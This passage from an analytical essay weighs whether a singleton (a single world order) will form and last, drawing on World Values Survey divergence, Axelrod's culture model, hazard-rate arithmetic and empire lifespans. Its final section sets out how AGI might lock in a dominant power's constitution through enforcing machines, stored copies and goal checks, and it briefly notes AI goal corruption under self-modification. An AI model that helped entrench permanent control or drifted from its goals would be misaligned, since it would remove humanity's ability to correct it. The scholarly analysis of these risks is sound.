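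### Forty years of survey answers

The World Values Survey has questioned representative samples of adults in seven rounds since 1981. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed answers to 40 questions about values from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part at least twice. The questions appeared in all seven rounds and included whether divorce or cheating on taxes can be justified and whether children should learn obedience.

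They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, calculated each country's average for every question, and measured how widely these averages were spread. The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions, which means that countries moved further apart on them. It grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience in children. The other three of the seven questions that diverged most were about divorce, suicide and abortion. All seven bear on *emancipative values*, which put the freedom of the individual ahead of obedience to the group.

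Australia and Pakistan show how this happened. When each country was first surveyed, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In the most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

These questions changed the most, and the average change across all 40 was much smaller. A country's distance from the global median, on a scale from 0 to 1, grew by about 0.003 per round on average, or about 0.02 over the whole period.

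The spread could also appear to grow if later rounds included a more varied set of countries. Jackson and Medvedev checked this by following 33 countries that had data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Those countries' values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, so the divergence seems to be real. But Jackson and Medvedev found no significant change between the 2000s and the 2010s, and think the divergence has gradually slowed.

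Countries in the same region became more alike over the same period. Jackson and Medvedev compared pairs of countries and found that the statistical link between geographic closeness and similar values roughly doubled between the first round and the last. Countries with similar religions also tended to have similar values. South Korea and Singapore now have more similar values than New Zealand and the Netherlands do, though all four are rich. If this trend continued, regional unions might become easier to form, but a world of a few large, internally similar blocs would still be multipolar.

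An earlier study of 18 countries, which Jackson and Medvedev cite, found a worldwide shift towards the traits of rich, individualist Western societies. Both findings can be true, because countries can all move in the same direction and still grow further apart if some move faster.

### Does wealth lead everyone to the same values?

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that economic development changes values, because people who feel secure care less about obedience to the group and more about expressing themselves. He did not expect contact between cultures alone to make their values converge. His colleague Christian Welzel added that wealth and security encourage emancipative values, which in turn encourage democracy. On their account, rich and poor countries may differ for a long time but should become more alike once all of them are rich.

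The survey partly supports this, since income was the best predictor of which countries shared values, ahead of geography and religion. But the link between wealth and having distinctive values was clear in Europe and not significant in Asia or Africa. Hong Kong and Canada both doubled their income per person between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. Over the same period, acceptance of homosexuality on the 0-to-1 scale rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

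A widening gap like this could be temporary. Imagine that acceptance of some practice follows the same S-shaped curve in two countries, but that one country is 30 years behind. If *m* is the year in which half the population accepts the practice, the share who accept it in year *t* might be

1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*t* − *m*)/10)).

If *m* is year 50 in the leading country and year 80 in the other, the gap is under 5 percentage points in year 20, about 64 points in year 65, and under 5 points again by year 110. Someone who surveyed the two countries only between years 20 and 60 would find them diverging rapidly, even though they would later agree almost completely.

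Some evidence fits this reading. South American countries have moved in the same direction as Europe and North America on the seven most divergent questions, and the divergence has slowed. Jackson and Medvedev accept that countries such as Saudi Arabia and Qatar may not have been rich long enough to become more secular. But average views on those seven questions have stayed about the same in Asia and Africa, and a delay does not explain why Pakistanis came to value obedience more.

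The main rival account is the sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt's theory of "multiple modernities", in which each society modernises along its own path. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that growing wealth and power may even have prompted some non-Western countries to reaffirm their own traditions. If so, further growth could push cultures apart. But they have not established that wealth causes either effect, and the period they studied, which began during the Cold War and soon after most colonial empires ended, may be a poor guide to later centuries.

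### Similar rules without similar values

Governments can become more alike even if their citizens don't. The sociologist John Meyer and his colleagues, who developed "world society" theory, argue that states with very different histories have adopted similar constitutions, ministries and school systems because they copy a shared model of a modern state. They also emphasise that what a state adopts on paper may have little to do with what it does.

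Robin Hanson thinks the copying goes further. In *The World Forager Elite*, a 2020 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that countries around the world regulate aircraft, radio frequencies and many other things in much the same way. He finds this puzzling, because if one country restricts a useful technology, competition should make its rivals more eager to adopt it.

Hanson's explanation is that the world's elites talk to one another, reach a consensus and press their governments to follow it. Regulators who depart from the consensus risk far more blame if something goes wrong. He compares this with how bands of foragers settled problems. They gossiped until they agreed, and anyone who then refused to go along lost status. His example is early 2020, when public health authorities at first planned to treat the new coronavirus like earlier ones. Elites discussed it and decided it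 was different, and most of the world soon adopted lockdowns and masks.

The pandemic is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests, because every government faced the same virus at the same time and could watch what happened elsewhere. Similar rules also have other explanations. Readers of Overcoming Bias replied that regulators in most industries may arrive at the same best practices, and cited Iran's legal kidney market and China's one-child policy as cases where countries chose different rules. Hanson doubts that the usual rules are the best ones, but he accepts John Nye's suggestion that the few countries able to use a new technology at first may set standards that cautious regulators elsewhere later copy. That would produce similar rules without a worldwide elite.

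Assadi takes seriously the possibility that convergence could lead to world government, since separate national elites might gradually merge into one that could coordinate policy everywhere. He points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules might make their economies more competitive. If that is right, a shared outlook can already limit competition to some extent. But he suspects that countries can make such choices partly because people now live so far above subsistence, which may not last.

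### The example of human cloning

Hanson and Assadi both use human cloning as an example. Hanson writes that many people expected China to defy the consensus against cloning, but that China did not.

The laws are less uniform than this suggests. In *Part Four: Cloning Policy in the United States*, The New Atlantis described the United States as lagging behind many other countries because it had no comprehensive national policy. The Food and Drug Administration had claimed authority over attempts to clone a person and said it would refuse permission, but only in a letter to research institutions that led to no further action. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning* describes how policies elsewhere differ in scope. Some cover one laboratory technique and others cover any method of creating genetically identical people, so a new technique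 may be illegal in one country but not in another.

States have not bound themselves to a common rule on human cloning either. *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater*, a law-review comment, points out that the United Nations General Assembly's resolution on the subject was non-binding. Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences* reports on a United Nations University analysis that argued the world should either outlaw human cloning or prepare to protect clones from abuse.

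The cloning example therefore supports Hanson's claim that governments can reach similar positions without a common ruler. But it is weak evidence that they would do so when the stakes were high, because a state that gave up cloning people lost almost nothing, and a state that tried it would not have threatened its neighbours. Nuclear weapons are a harder test, and North Korea built them despite near-universal disapproval. Loss of status strongly deters officials who want the respect of foreign colleagues, but only weakly deters a government that believes its survival is at stake. An elite consensus of this kind could have a great deal of control over policy and still lack the security that a singleton needs.

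Hanson doesn't expect the consensus to last. He has written on Overcoming Bias that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single dominant culture among the world's elites. In a later post, *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?*, he argues that cultures improve only when several compete. A single world culture would have nothing to correct its mistakes, so he expects the civilisation that shares it to decline and others to replace it. This worry is separate from his fear that a world government would decay, since it applies even if no such government forms.

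### Why copying may stop short of agreement

In some early mathematical models, people who keep copying those around them must all end up the same. *Small Worlds and Cultural Polarization* recounts how Abelson and Harary proved that unanimity was inevitable in a suitably connected network. The political scientist Robert Axelrod found a simple way in which copying can fail to produce unanimity. He presented his model in an article (Axelrod 1997) and describes it in detail in his book *The Complexity of Cooperation*.

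The model is a square grid of 100 sites, which one can think of as villages. Each village has a culture made up of several *features*, such as language, religion and style of dress. For each feature, it has one of several possible *traits*. With five features and ten traits, a culture is a string of five digits, and every village starts with a random one. The program then repeats three steps:

1. It picks a village at random, and one of that village's neighbours to the north, south, east or west.
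2. The two interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they already agree.
3. If they interact, the village copies its neighbour's trait on one feature where they differ.

For example, a village with the culture 82330 and a neighbour with 67730 agree on two features out of five, so they have a 40% chance of interacting. If they do, the village might copy the neighbour's first digit and become 62330. They would then agree on three features and have a 60% chance of interacting next time.

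In the model, every interaction makes two neighbours more alike, but neighbours with nothing in common never interact. The process therefore stops when each pair of neighbours agrees on everything or on nothing. In 100 runs with five features and ten possible traits per feature, the median number of separate cultural regions at the end was three, and only 14% of runs ended with one.

The next table gives the average number of regions left at the end for different numbers of features and traits. The percentages in brackets, which follow from the model's rules, are the chance that two neighbours start with nothing in common. This is (1 − 1/*q*)^*F* for *F* features with *q* traits each.

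| | 5 traits | 10 traits | 15 traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features | 1.0 (33%) | 3.2 (59%) | 20.0 (71%) |
| 10 features | 1.0 (11%) | 1.0 (35%) | 1.4 (50%) |
| 15 features | 1.0 (4%) | 1.0 (21%) | 1.2 (36%) |

More traits per feature make neighbours less likely to match on anything, so more regions survive. More features have the opposite effect, which surprised Axelrod. With more features, two neighbours are more likely to match on at least one, and one match is enough for them to start interacting.

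Villages also converged more when they had contact over longer distances. Averaged over the nine combinations in the table, the number of regions fell from 3.4 when each village had four neighbours to 1.5 when it had twelve. Beyond a certain size, larger maps also ended up with fewer regions. With five features and 15 traits, the number of regions peaked at about 23 on a 12-by-12 grid and fell to about two on a 100-by-100 grid. Large maps take much longer to settle, which gives traits more time to spread across boundaries. In one run on the largest map, two regions survived: one had 9,999 villages, and the other was a single village that had nothing in common with its neighbours.

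*Aligning Simulation Models* (Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues, 1995) reproduced Axelrod's results by adapting a different program. The adapted program's output was statistically indistinguishable from Axelrod's in eleven of twelve comparisons. In the twelfth, on a 20-by-20 grid, it left about nine regions on average, compared with Axelrod's 16, so the exact numbers are less dependable than the general pattern.

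### What mathematicians have proved about the model

According to *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture*, every run of the model on a finite grid eventually reaches an *absorbing state*, which it can never leave. A world with one culture is an absorbing state, but so is a world divided among cultures that have nothing in common. The model therefore does not guarantee that the world will end up with a single culture.

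Other proofs concern the simpler case in which the villages stand in a line. Simulations had suggested that the outcome depends on whether features outnumber traits. *Consensus in the two-state Axelrod model* (Lanchier and Schweinsberg, 2011) proved part of this for an infinitely long line. If each feature has only two possible traits, the chance that any two given villages agree on a feature approaches 100% over time, however many features there are. *The Axelrod model for the dissemination of culture revisited* (Lanchier, 2012) proved that when traits sufficiently outnumber features, the line freezes into separate cultures, whose number grows in proportion to the population. With five features, nine traits are enough.

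Axelrod's villages change only by copying, whereas real people also make mistakes and try new things. If a village that has nothing in common with its neighbour adopts one of the neighbour's traits by chance, the two can start to interact and the boundary between them may dissolve. Follow-up studies found that random changes of this kind make the diversity in Axelrod's model collapse, as Flache and Macy (2011) explain in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*.

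Flache and Macy then changed the model so that influence comes from a group instead of one neighbour at a time. A village that picks up a foreign habit by chance is likely to lose it, because the people around it still do things the old way. Diversity was much more robust than in Axelrod's version. They conclude that lasting diversity may depend on how well cultural groups discourage experimentation.

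These models are useful mainly because they refute the claim that contact and copying must lead to a single culture. We can't use them to predict whether the real world will have one, since nobody knows how many "features" a real culture has or how often people copy a group rather than a neighbour. Unlike the villages in Axelrod's model, real powers with nothing in common still trade with, spy on and fight each other. His model also makes no trait better than any other. If some values were easier to defend on reflection, they would have an advantage that no trait has in the model, and convergence would be more likely than his results suggest.

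The model also leaves out deliberate attempts to be different. Axelrod lists this among the other reasons cultures stay apart, since people who identify with one group often exaggerate how it differs from others. Jackson and Medvedev mention that Russia has presented its war in Ukraine as a war against Western values. A government that benefits from such a contrast has a reason to maintain it, even if its citizens have a lot of contact with foreigners.

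### Which values would have to converge?

For a singleton to form through shared values, people would need to agree on who should control dangerous weapons, how to settle borders, and what the whole world should aim for. They would not need to agree about most of what these surveys measure. A world federation could leave divorce law to its members, for example. Answers to forty questions about personal morality, family life and trust in institutions are at best an indirect guide to whether people agree on what a singleton would require.

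Similar answers might not mean compatible aims. If people in every country came to believe that their own nation should come before all others, the spread between countries on that question would fall to zero, and Jackson and Medvedev's method would show complete convergence. Yet those people's aims would conflict, as Francis I's and Charles V's did when both wanted Milan. National averages can also hide disagreement within countries. Jackson and Medvedev note that India and South Africa may look similar to other countries on average because their own citizens disagree so much.

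Surveys of whole populations are also weak evidence about the people who would make the decision. A sample of 1,500 adults would include only one or two people from the most powerful thousandth of the population. Hanson could therefore be right that elites are converging while Jackson and Medvedev are right that populations are not. This difference would matter more in a country where voters could remove a government that seemed ready to hand power to foreigners than in one where leaders could ignore public opinion.

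The survey evidence therefore counts against the hope that trade and prosperity are already producing shared values by themselves. It does not show whether the few governments able to block a singleton could come to want the same world order, because nobody has measured what their leaders would accept.

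## Does any lasting chance of consolidation make a singleton certain in the end?

Conquest, agreement and convergence all face serious obstacles, and none of them looks likely in any particular decade. But the singleton hypothesis sets no deadline. A poker player who bets everything on every hand will eventually go broke, even with very good cards, because a single loss ends the game. Going broke, one of the examples in Arbital's *Absorbing barrier*, is an absorbing state, like the ones in which runs of Axelrod's model of culture end. If a singleton is an absorbing state and a multipolar world is not, one might argue as follows:

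1. In every century without a singleton, there is some chance that one will form.
2. Once a singleton forms, it never ends.
3. Intelligent life from Earth continues for an unlimited number of centuries.
4. So the probability that the world is under a singleton gets closer and closer to 100%.

This argument is a reconstruction based on Bostrom's suggestion that a singleton might be permanently stable, and he does not make it himself. Others have made similar arguments. According to *Paths to singleton*, a singleton would almost certainly be stable once someone achieved it, while a multipolar world could either persist or produce a singleton. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik asks whether a civilisation's goals will ever stop changing. He compares the process to a golf ball that rolls around at random until it drops into a hole and stays there, but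 he warns that the ball might never fall in, or that something might knock it out again.

### Wendt's inevitable world state

The political scientist Alexander Wendt makes the most developed argument of this kind in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003). He describes five stages: a system of states, a society of states, a world society, collective security and a world state. He argues that each of the first four is unstable. For example, in a society of states, members recognise one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars, which new weapons make more destructive. In a world society, states renounce war but have no protection against one that changes its mind. Under collective security, they promise to defend one another, but nobody has the right to stop a member from leaving and rearming.

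Wendt accepts that the world could slip back a stage or more, but he thinks the same pressures would push it forward again. He argues that even if the Axis powers had conquered the world, the people they ruled would either have broken up the empire or won recognition within it, turning it into a world state. He guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years, though his argument doesn't depend on the date.

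He doesn't use probabilities, but his claim that setbacks are temporary has the same structure as the numbered argument. If each attempt at collective security takes 200 years and has a 1 in 20 chance of leading to a world state, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts, or 18,000 years, is about 99%.

This assumes that the odds stay the same after each failure. They might get worse if each collapse made governments less willing to try again. Wendt expects the reverse, because people would remember the wars that followed and because destructive weapons would spread to small states and groups, which could then threaten the great powers. He also qualifies the word "inevitable", since an asteroid, a plague or an ecological collapse could prevent a world state from forming, and an outside shock could destroy one that already existed.

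### The arithmetic

The chance that a singleton forms in a given century, if none has formed before, is a *hazard rate*. If it is always *p*, the probability that a singleton has formed after *n* centuries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the chance of a singleton forming is 1% a century, the cumulative chance is about 10% after 10 centuries, 63% after 100 and 99% after 459. At 0.1% a century, reaching 99% takes about 4,600 centuries. A lower chance per century delays the singleton but doesn't make it any less certain in the end. So someone who thinks that every route to a singleton is very unlikely seems forced to accept that one of them will almost certainly succeed.

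But some chance in every century doesn't make a singleton certain, because the chance could shrink. If it starts at 1% and halves each century, it never reaches zero, but the probability that a singleton ever forms is only about 2% (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on).

More generally, if *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and so on are the hazards in successive centuries, the probability that a singleton never forms is

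(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)(1 − *h*₃)…

As long as no single hazard is 100%, this falls to zero only if the sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ + … *diverges*, meaning that it grows without limit. The table shows how strongly the result depends on how fast the hazards decline.

| What happens to a 1% hazard | Chance that a singleton ever forms |
|---|---|
| It stays at 1% | 100% |
| It falls by a hundredth of its value each century | 63% |
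| It falls by a tenth of its value each century | 10% |
| It halves each century | 2% |
| It is 1% divided by the number of the century (1%, 0.5%, 0.33%, …) | 100%, but reaching even odds takes about 10³⁰ centuries |

In the last row, the sum diverges so slowly that the mathematical certainty has no practical meaning. The argument works on a useful timescale only if the hazard stays above some fixed level or falls very slowly.

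### Why the hazard might fall

MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. He argues that what has kept societies changing may soon stop. New technology has often upset the balance of power, but if a civilisation ever discovers nearly everything there is to discover, that upheaval will end, because a breakthrough could no longer give one power a decisive lead. Assadi similarly argues that if technology stagnates for long enough, the practices that give competitors an advantage may stay the same indefinitely, and so may the rivalry between those who use them.

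Borders could also become harder to change. If defence became permanently much easier than attack, even weak powers could keep their independence. MacAskill thinks this could happen once people settle other star systems, since whoever first claimed a system might be able to hold it for good. The chance of consolidation could then fall quickly, because sending the first spacecraft would take relatively little energy. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's output could send small craft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If several powers launched such craft before any of them had defeated the others, the best opportunity for a singleton might have passed.

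### Why it might rise first

Before any of this happens, the hazard might rise sharply, for example if rapid progress in AI turned a small lead into a decisive one. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that the relative power of nations cannot keep shifting dramatically for long. The paper calls it implausible that several groups would hold a decisive strategic advantage at different times and none would use it to entrench its influence.

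In Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023), 59 forecasters gave a 33% chance that the transition would result in a singleton rather than a multipolar world. At a constant hazard of 1% a century, it would take about 4,000 years to reach the same probability. But a temporary rise in the hazard does not make a singleton certain in the end. If the hazard were 1% in the century after the transition and then halved every century, the total probability would rise from 33% to only about 34%.

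It may therefore make more sense to count transitions than centuries. If there were three such transitions, each with an independent 33% chance of producing a singleton, the chance of at least one singleton would be about 70%. With ten transitions, it would be about 98%. Bostrom's idea that a second kind of machine mind might follow the first is a reason to expect more than one transition, but if technology has limits, the number of transitions must be finite.

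Growing support for a common authority could also raise the hazard, though public approval seems to be a poor measure of it. Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Is World Government Inevitable?*, cites a 1951 poll in which 49% of Americans wanted to turn the United Nations into a world government with control of all nations' armed forces, including their own. In July 2026 he added that about 72% of the world's people had recently supported a democratic world government focused on global issues. The two questions differ, so the figures do not establish a trend. No such government exists 75 years after the 1951 poll, which suggests that something other than a lack of public support is holding it back.

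### Other ways for history to settle

Even if the world eventually settles into a steady state, that state need not be a singleton. Baumann (2019), in *How can we influence the long-term future?*, lists three possible steady states: a singleton, a stable division of power among several actors, and extinction. He thinks it unclear whether the world will ever reach any of them.

Once there are several absorbing states, they compete. Let *s* be the chance per century that a singleton forms, *x* the chance of extinction, and *m* the chance that the world settles permanently into secure independent powers. If all three stay constant, the probability that the world ends up with a singleton is

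*s* / (*s* + *x* + *m*).

If *s* is 1% and the other two are 0.5% each, the chance that a singleton ever forms is 50%. After 100 centuries, there is a 43% chance that a singleton has formed, a 43% chance that one of the other two outcomes has happened, and a 13% chance that none of the three has happened.

Making all three hazards ten times smaller would delay the outcome but leave the final probability of a singleton at 50%. So we can't tell whether a singleton will form just from the fact that it has a lasting chance. For the singleton hypothesis to be more likely true than not, as Bostrom thinks it is, the hazard of a singleton has to exceed the other two combined.

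The extinction hazard may need adjusting, because the hypothesis is about all intelligent life from Earth, not only humans. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. If half of all human extinctions led to such a successor, and it faced the same hazards, the probability of a singleton would rise from 50% to 57%. Machines that wiped out humanity and carried on would also count as intelligent life from Earth.

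The answer also depends on where one draws the line between a singleton and a multipolar world. Baumann treats a world whose powers all agree to pursue a single compromise between their values as equivalent to a singleton. If any of those powers could still withdraw, that world would lack the security a singleton needs. Counting it as a singleton would move probability from *m* to *s* without changing what people expect to happen.

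A forecast by the philosopher Bertrand Russell, which Hanson quotes, shows how easy it is to underestimate how long history can take to reach a final state. Russell wrote in 1950 that, unless something quite unforeseeable occurred, one of three things would happen before the end of the century: human life would end, a catastrophe would return the survivors to barbarism, or a single government would control all the major weapons of war. None of the three happened. Russell may have been right that a world of nuclear-armed rivals was dangerous, but it lasted longer than he expected. Barbarism also need not have been final, since the survivors could have rebuilt.

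### What if singletons fall apart?

Suppose now that a singleton can end. If one forms with a chance of 1% a century, and an existing one dissolves with a chance of 2% a century, the world will switch back and forth. An average singleton will last 5,000 years, and the average gap between them will be 10,000 years. In the long run, the share of time the world spends under a singleton is

*f* / (*f* + *d*),

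where *f* is the chance of formation and *d* is the chance of dissolution. Here that is one-third.

In this example, the probability that at least one singleton has formed still approaches 100%, so the singleton hypothesis would be true even though the world would be multipolar most of the time.

Assadi points out that a world government could last a million years, break up into competing states and still have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time left before the Earth can no longer support life. This is right if a world government forms only once. But if a new one formed an average of 10,000 years after each breakup, and each lasted a million years on average, the world would spend about 99% of its time under a world government.

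A collapsed singleton might also make the next one easier to form. Hanson thinks the history of China suggests that a "world" government is hard to stop once it has started, because the ideal of a single realm outlived the periods in which the empire failed. But China was unified for only about 54% of the years between 221 BC and 1911. By the formula above, formation would have been only about 1.2 times as likely as dissolution in any given year.

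The arithmetic that seems to make a singleton certain also implies that one facing even a small constant risk of overthrow would eventually fall. Tomasik quotes a similar argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI which changes itself without proving each change safe will eventually go wrong. If each change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, it has effectively no chance of getting through a billion changes unharmed.

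A singleton could last for ever only if its risk of falling shrank fast enough that the risks, added up over all future periods, came to a finite total. MacAskill calls one way this might happen "lock-in escape velocity", in which a world government secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. If its chance of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, it has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the chance stays at 10% in every period, it will eventually lose power, even though each period is twice as long as the last.

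The premise that a singleton would never end may be too strong. Technically Exists (2018) points out that if some threat is inevitable for every possible agency, then no singleton can prevent all threats to itself. A more realistic premise is that a singleton would last as long as intelligent life does. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he identifies the idea of societies that stay stable for billions of years as a weak point in his case.

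### Doubt is not a hazard

People easily confuse the chance that an event will happen in a given century with their own uncertainty about whether it can happen at all. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that a coin is fair and a 40% chance that it has tails on both sides. The probability of heads on the first toss is 30%. With more tosses, the probability of at least one head approaches 60% rather than 100%, because there is a 40% chance that the coin can never land heads.

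The same is true of a singleton. *Paths to singleton* distinguishes three possibilities for a world of competing agents. A singleton may be impossible or require prohibitive resources, it may be so easy to form that it will probably happen even if nobody tries, or it may be possible only with an extraordinary effort. In the first case, the hazard is always zero. Someone who gives this case a probability of 40% cannot be more than 60% confident that a singleton will ever form, however much time there is. They should be less confident still if they think that, in the third case, agents will probably never make the effort.

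Evidence would gradually change these probabilities. Suppose someone is 40% sure that the hazard is zero and 60% sure that it is 1% a century. If 100 centuries passed without a singleton, they should be about 65% sure that it is zero. After 459 centuries, they should be almost 99% sure. The few thousand years since the first states are much less informative, especially if nobody had the means to rule the whole planet until recently.

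### How much time is there?

Intelligent life has a finite but possibly very long future. If the Earth stayed habitable for another 500 million years, and civilisation lasted that long, a constant chance of only one in a million per century that a singleton forms would make one more than 99% likely. If civilisation lasted only another thousand years, even a 1% chance per century would make one less than 10% likely.

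Civilisation might also be interrupted. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates collapse and recovery in ten possible futures for a civilisation that began on Earth. Each future's *duty cycle*, the share of time in which the civilisation is technologically active, falls between about 0.38 and 1. If a singleton could form only during active periods, a duty cycle of 0.38 would reduce a hazard of 1% a century to an average of 0.38%. Reaching a 99% chance of a singleton would then take about 1,200 centuries instead of 459.

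Even if the argument is right, it gives little reason to expect a singleton soon. A constant hazard that made a singleton 99% likely within a million years would give it only about a 0.05% chance of forming in the next hundred. Baumann guesses that the chance of reaching any steady state within a thousand years is less than 50%, assuming that humanity survives. At a constant rate, that puts the combined chance of a singleton or a stable division of power below about 7% a century. He made this guess in 2019, partly because he doubted that advanced AI would arrive soon. AI has advanced so quickly since then that his figure may now be too low, but that reason for raising it depends on what AI might do, rather than on small chances adding up over long periods.

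The argument therefore depends on the claim that the chance of a singleton never fades. If that is true, a singleton would form at some point even if it didn't last, and a few hundred thousand years would be long enough at many plausible hazard rates. But if the chance shrinks quickly, or if extinction or a secure balance of power is likely to come first, extra time adds almost nothing. Defending the claim requires a reason to think, as Wendt does, that independent powers will keep running into crises that could unite them, and a reason to think they will never find a way to make their independence safe. It isn't enough that a singleton will always be possible, because something can stay possible forever and still have only a 2% chance of ever happening.

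## Would a singleton last once formed?

Bostrom thinks a singleton might last for ever, but the large states of the past lasted nowhere near that long. In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman analysed 41 empires from between 3000 BC and AD 600, using dates that Taagepera had compiled. According to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, their average lifetime was 220 years. Elam, in what is now Iran, lasted longest, at about 1,000 years, while the Yuen-Yuen of Central Asia lasted about 30.

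Arbesman found that the lifetimes roughly fit an *exponential distribution*, in which the probability that an empire lasts at least *t* years is

*e*^(−*t*/220).

On this curve, about 63% of empires last a century, 10% last 500 years and 1% last 1,000. The distribution is *memoryless*, so an empire's age doesn't affect its risk of falling. One that had stood for 300 years was as likely to fall in the next decade as one that had just formed.

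*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) found the same pattern in a larger set of 168 empires, which lasted 298 years on average. The averages depend on when historians say each empire began and ended. Elam lasted about 2,000 years by Ciliberti's dates, twice as long as by Arbesman's.

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, got a different result for young states. As Resilience explains, the risk of collapse in both of their datasets rose over a state's first two centuries and then stayed high. Neither they nor Arbesman nor Ciliberti found that states generally become safer with age. A singleton could last for ever only if its risk of falling kept shrinking.

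### What would a singleton escape?

None of these states ruled the world, so some of the things that destroyed them might not threaten a singleton. The table sorts the main causes of collapse.

| Cause | How it ends a regime | Does a singleton escape it by definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside rivals | Another state conquers or outgrows it | Yes, while no independent power is within reach |
| Succession | The ruler dies, and the heirs fight or change course | No |
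| Revolt | Soldiers, subjects or provinces overthrow it or break away | Only at first, since stronger rebels may appear later |
| Administrative decay | Officials become so corrupt or incompetent that orders have little effect | No |

How much longer a singleton would last without rivals depends on what share of past states fell because of rivals. Suppose the causes of collapse act independently. If rivals accounted for half of all collapses, removing them would double the average lifetime in Arbesman's sample to 440 years. If they accounted for three-quarters, the average would rise to 880 years. Even removing 99% of the risk of collapse would raise it only to 22,000 years.

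Researchers disagree about how much outside shocks matter. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), the archaeologist Tim Kohler, who worked on the study of ageing states, says that droughts and other catastrophes are often just triggers, and that whether they bring a society down depends on what is happening inside it. Ciliberti puts more weight on the shocks. He found that empires lasting less than three centuries typically stayed near their greatest size until they ended, and infers that invasions, climate crises and similar rare events are the more likely causes of their end.

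But Ciliberti measured an empire's size by counting the modern countries within its borders. An empire can keep all its territory while its treasury empties and its generals plot against each other, so a stable size does not show that it is healthy.

Rivals also give a government a reason to stay competent. A singleton would lack that pressure, so it might decay further than any empire could survive. But decay is often fatal because a neighbour takes advantage of it. Without neighbours, a badly run world government could last much longer, until some province or faction inside it became strong enough to overthrow it.

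### Caplan on how totalitarian regimes end

The economist Bryan Caplan considers the most frightening kind of singleton, a totalitarian one, in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In extracts he published in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, he observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's Germany ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let people in China resume fairly normal lives and began introducing a market economy.

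Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or were just unlucky. He thinks their survival depended on whether the next leaders would be as committed as the last. But a totalitarian state with freer neighbours must either let its future leaders learn about the outside world, which may destroy their faith in the system, or keep them ignorant and risk falling dangerously far behind its rivals.

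North Korea fits this account. Its ruling family has passed power from father to son twice while keeping most of the population isolated, and its economy is now tiny compared with South Korea's. The regime has survived, but few governments would accept such isolation and economic weakness in order to survive.

A totalitarian world government would escape the dilemma, because it would have no rivals to fall behind and no freer country for its future leaders to envy. Caplan therefore thinks the main political danger is movement towards world government. He considers any technology that helps solve the problem of succession the main technological danger.

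His evidence comes from only a few regimes, and future leaders might lose faith for other reasons. They could read old books, for example, or notice that the official account of the world was false. The dilemma also applies much less to a democratic singleton, which could change leaders routinely and would not need to hide anything from them. It might instead be vulnerable because voters could choose to break it up.

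### A constitution that machines enforce

Human rulers cannot be sure that their successors will share their aims. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could remove this limit. *Lock-in* is an event after which some feature of the long-run future is largely settled, such as who rules or by what values. MacAskill summarises their argument in his Forethought essay. He imagines a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely, and describes four steps:

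1. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means to do so. The AGI might run the country itself. Alternatively, every military and police machine might obey the constitution, watch for attempts to build machines that do not, and refer unclear cases to the AGI.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
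4. As the working machines learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

Storing copies protects well against separate accidents. Suppose ten vaults each have an independent 10% chance of being destroyed in any century, and the surviving vaults always replace the lost copies. The chance of losing all ten in the same century is 1 in 10 billion. But if there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of something disabling all of them together, such as a traitor with access to every vault, the arrangement would last about a million years on average. Adding more vaults would barely help.

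Checking against the original matters because small changes can add up. Suppose each generation of machines decides 1% of cases differently from the one before, and inspectors can detect only differences larger than that. If they compared each generation only with its predecessor, the fiftieth could decide about half of all cases differently from the first, even though every generation had passed inspection. Comparing each one with the original would keep the difference to about 1%.

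Assadi gives similar reasons for thinking that AGI could preserve values. Writing values down always loses some information, and books can perish. A machine could preserve much more detail with digital error correction, which repairs damaged data. It could also respond intelligently to threats to its hardware. If its goals drifted anyway, someone might be able to reset it to an earlier state.

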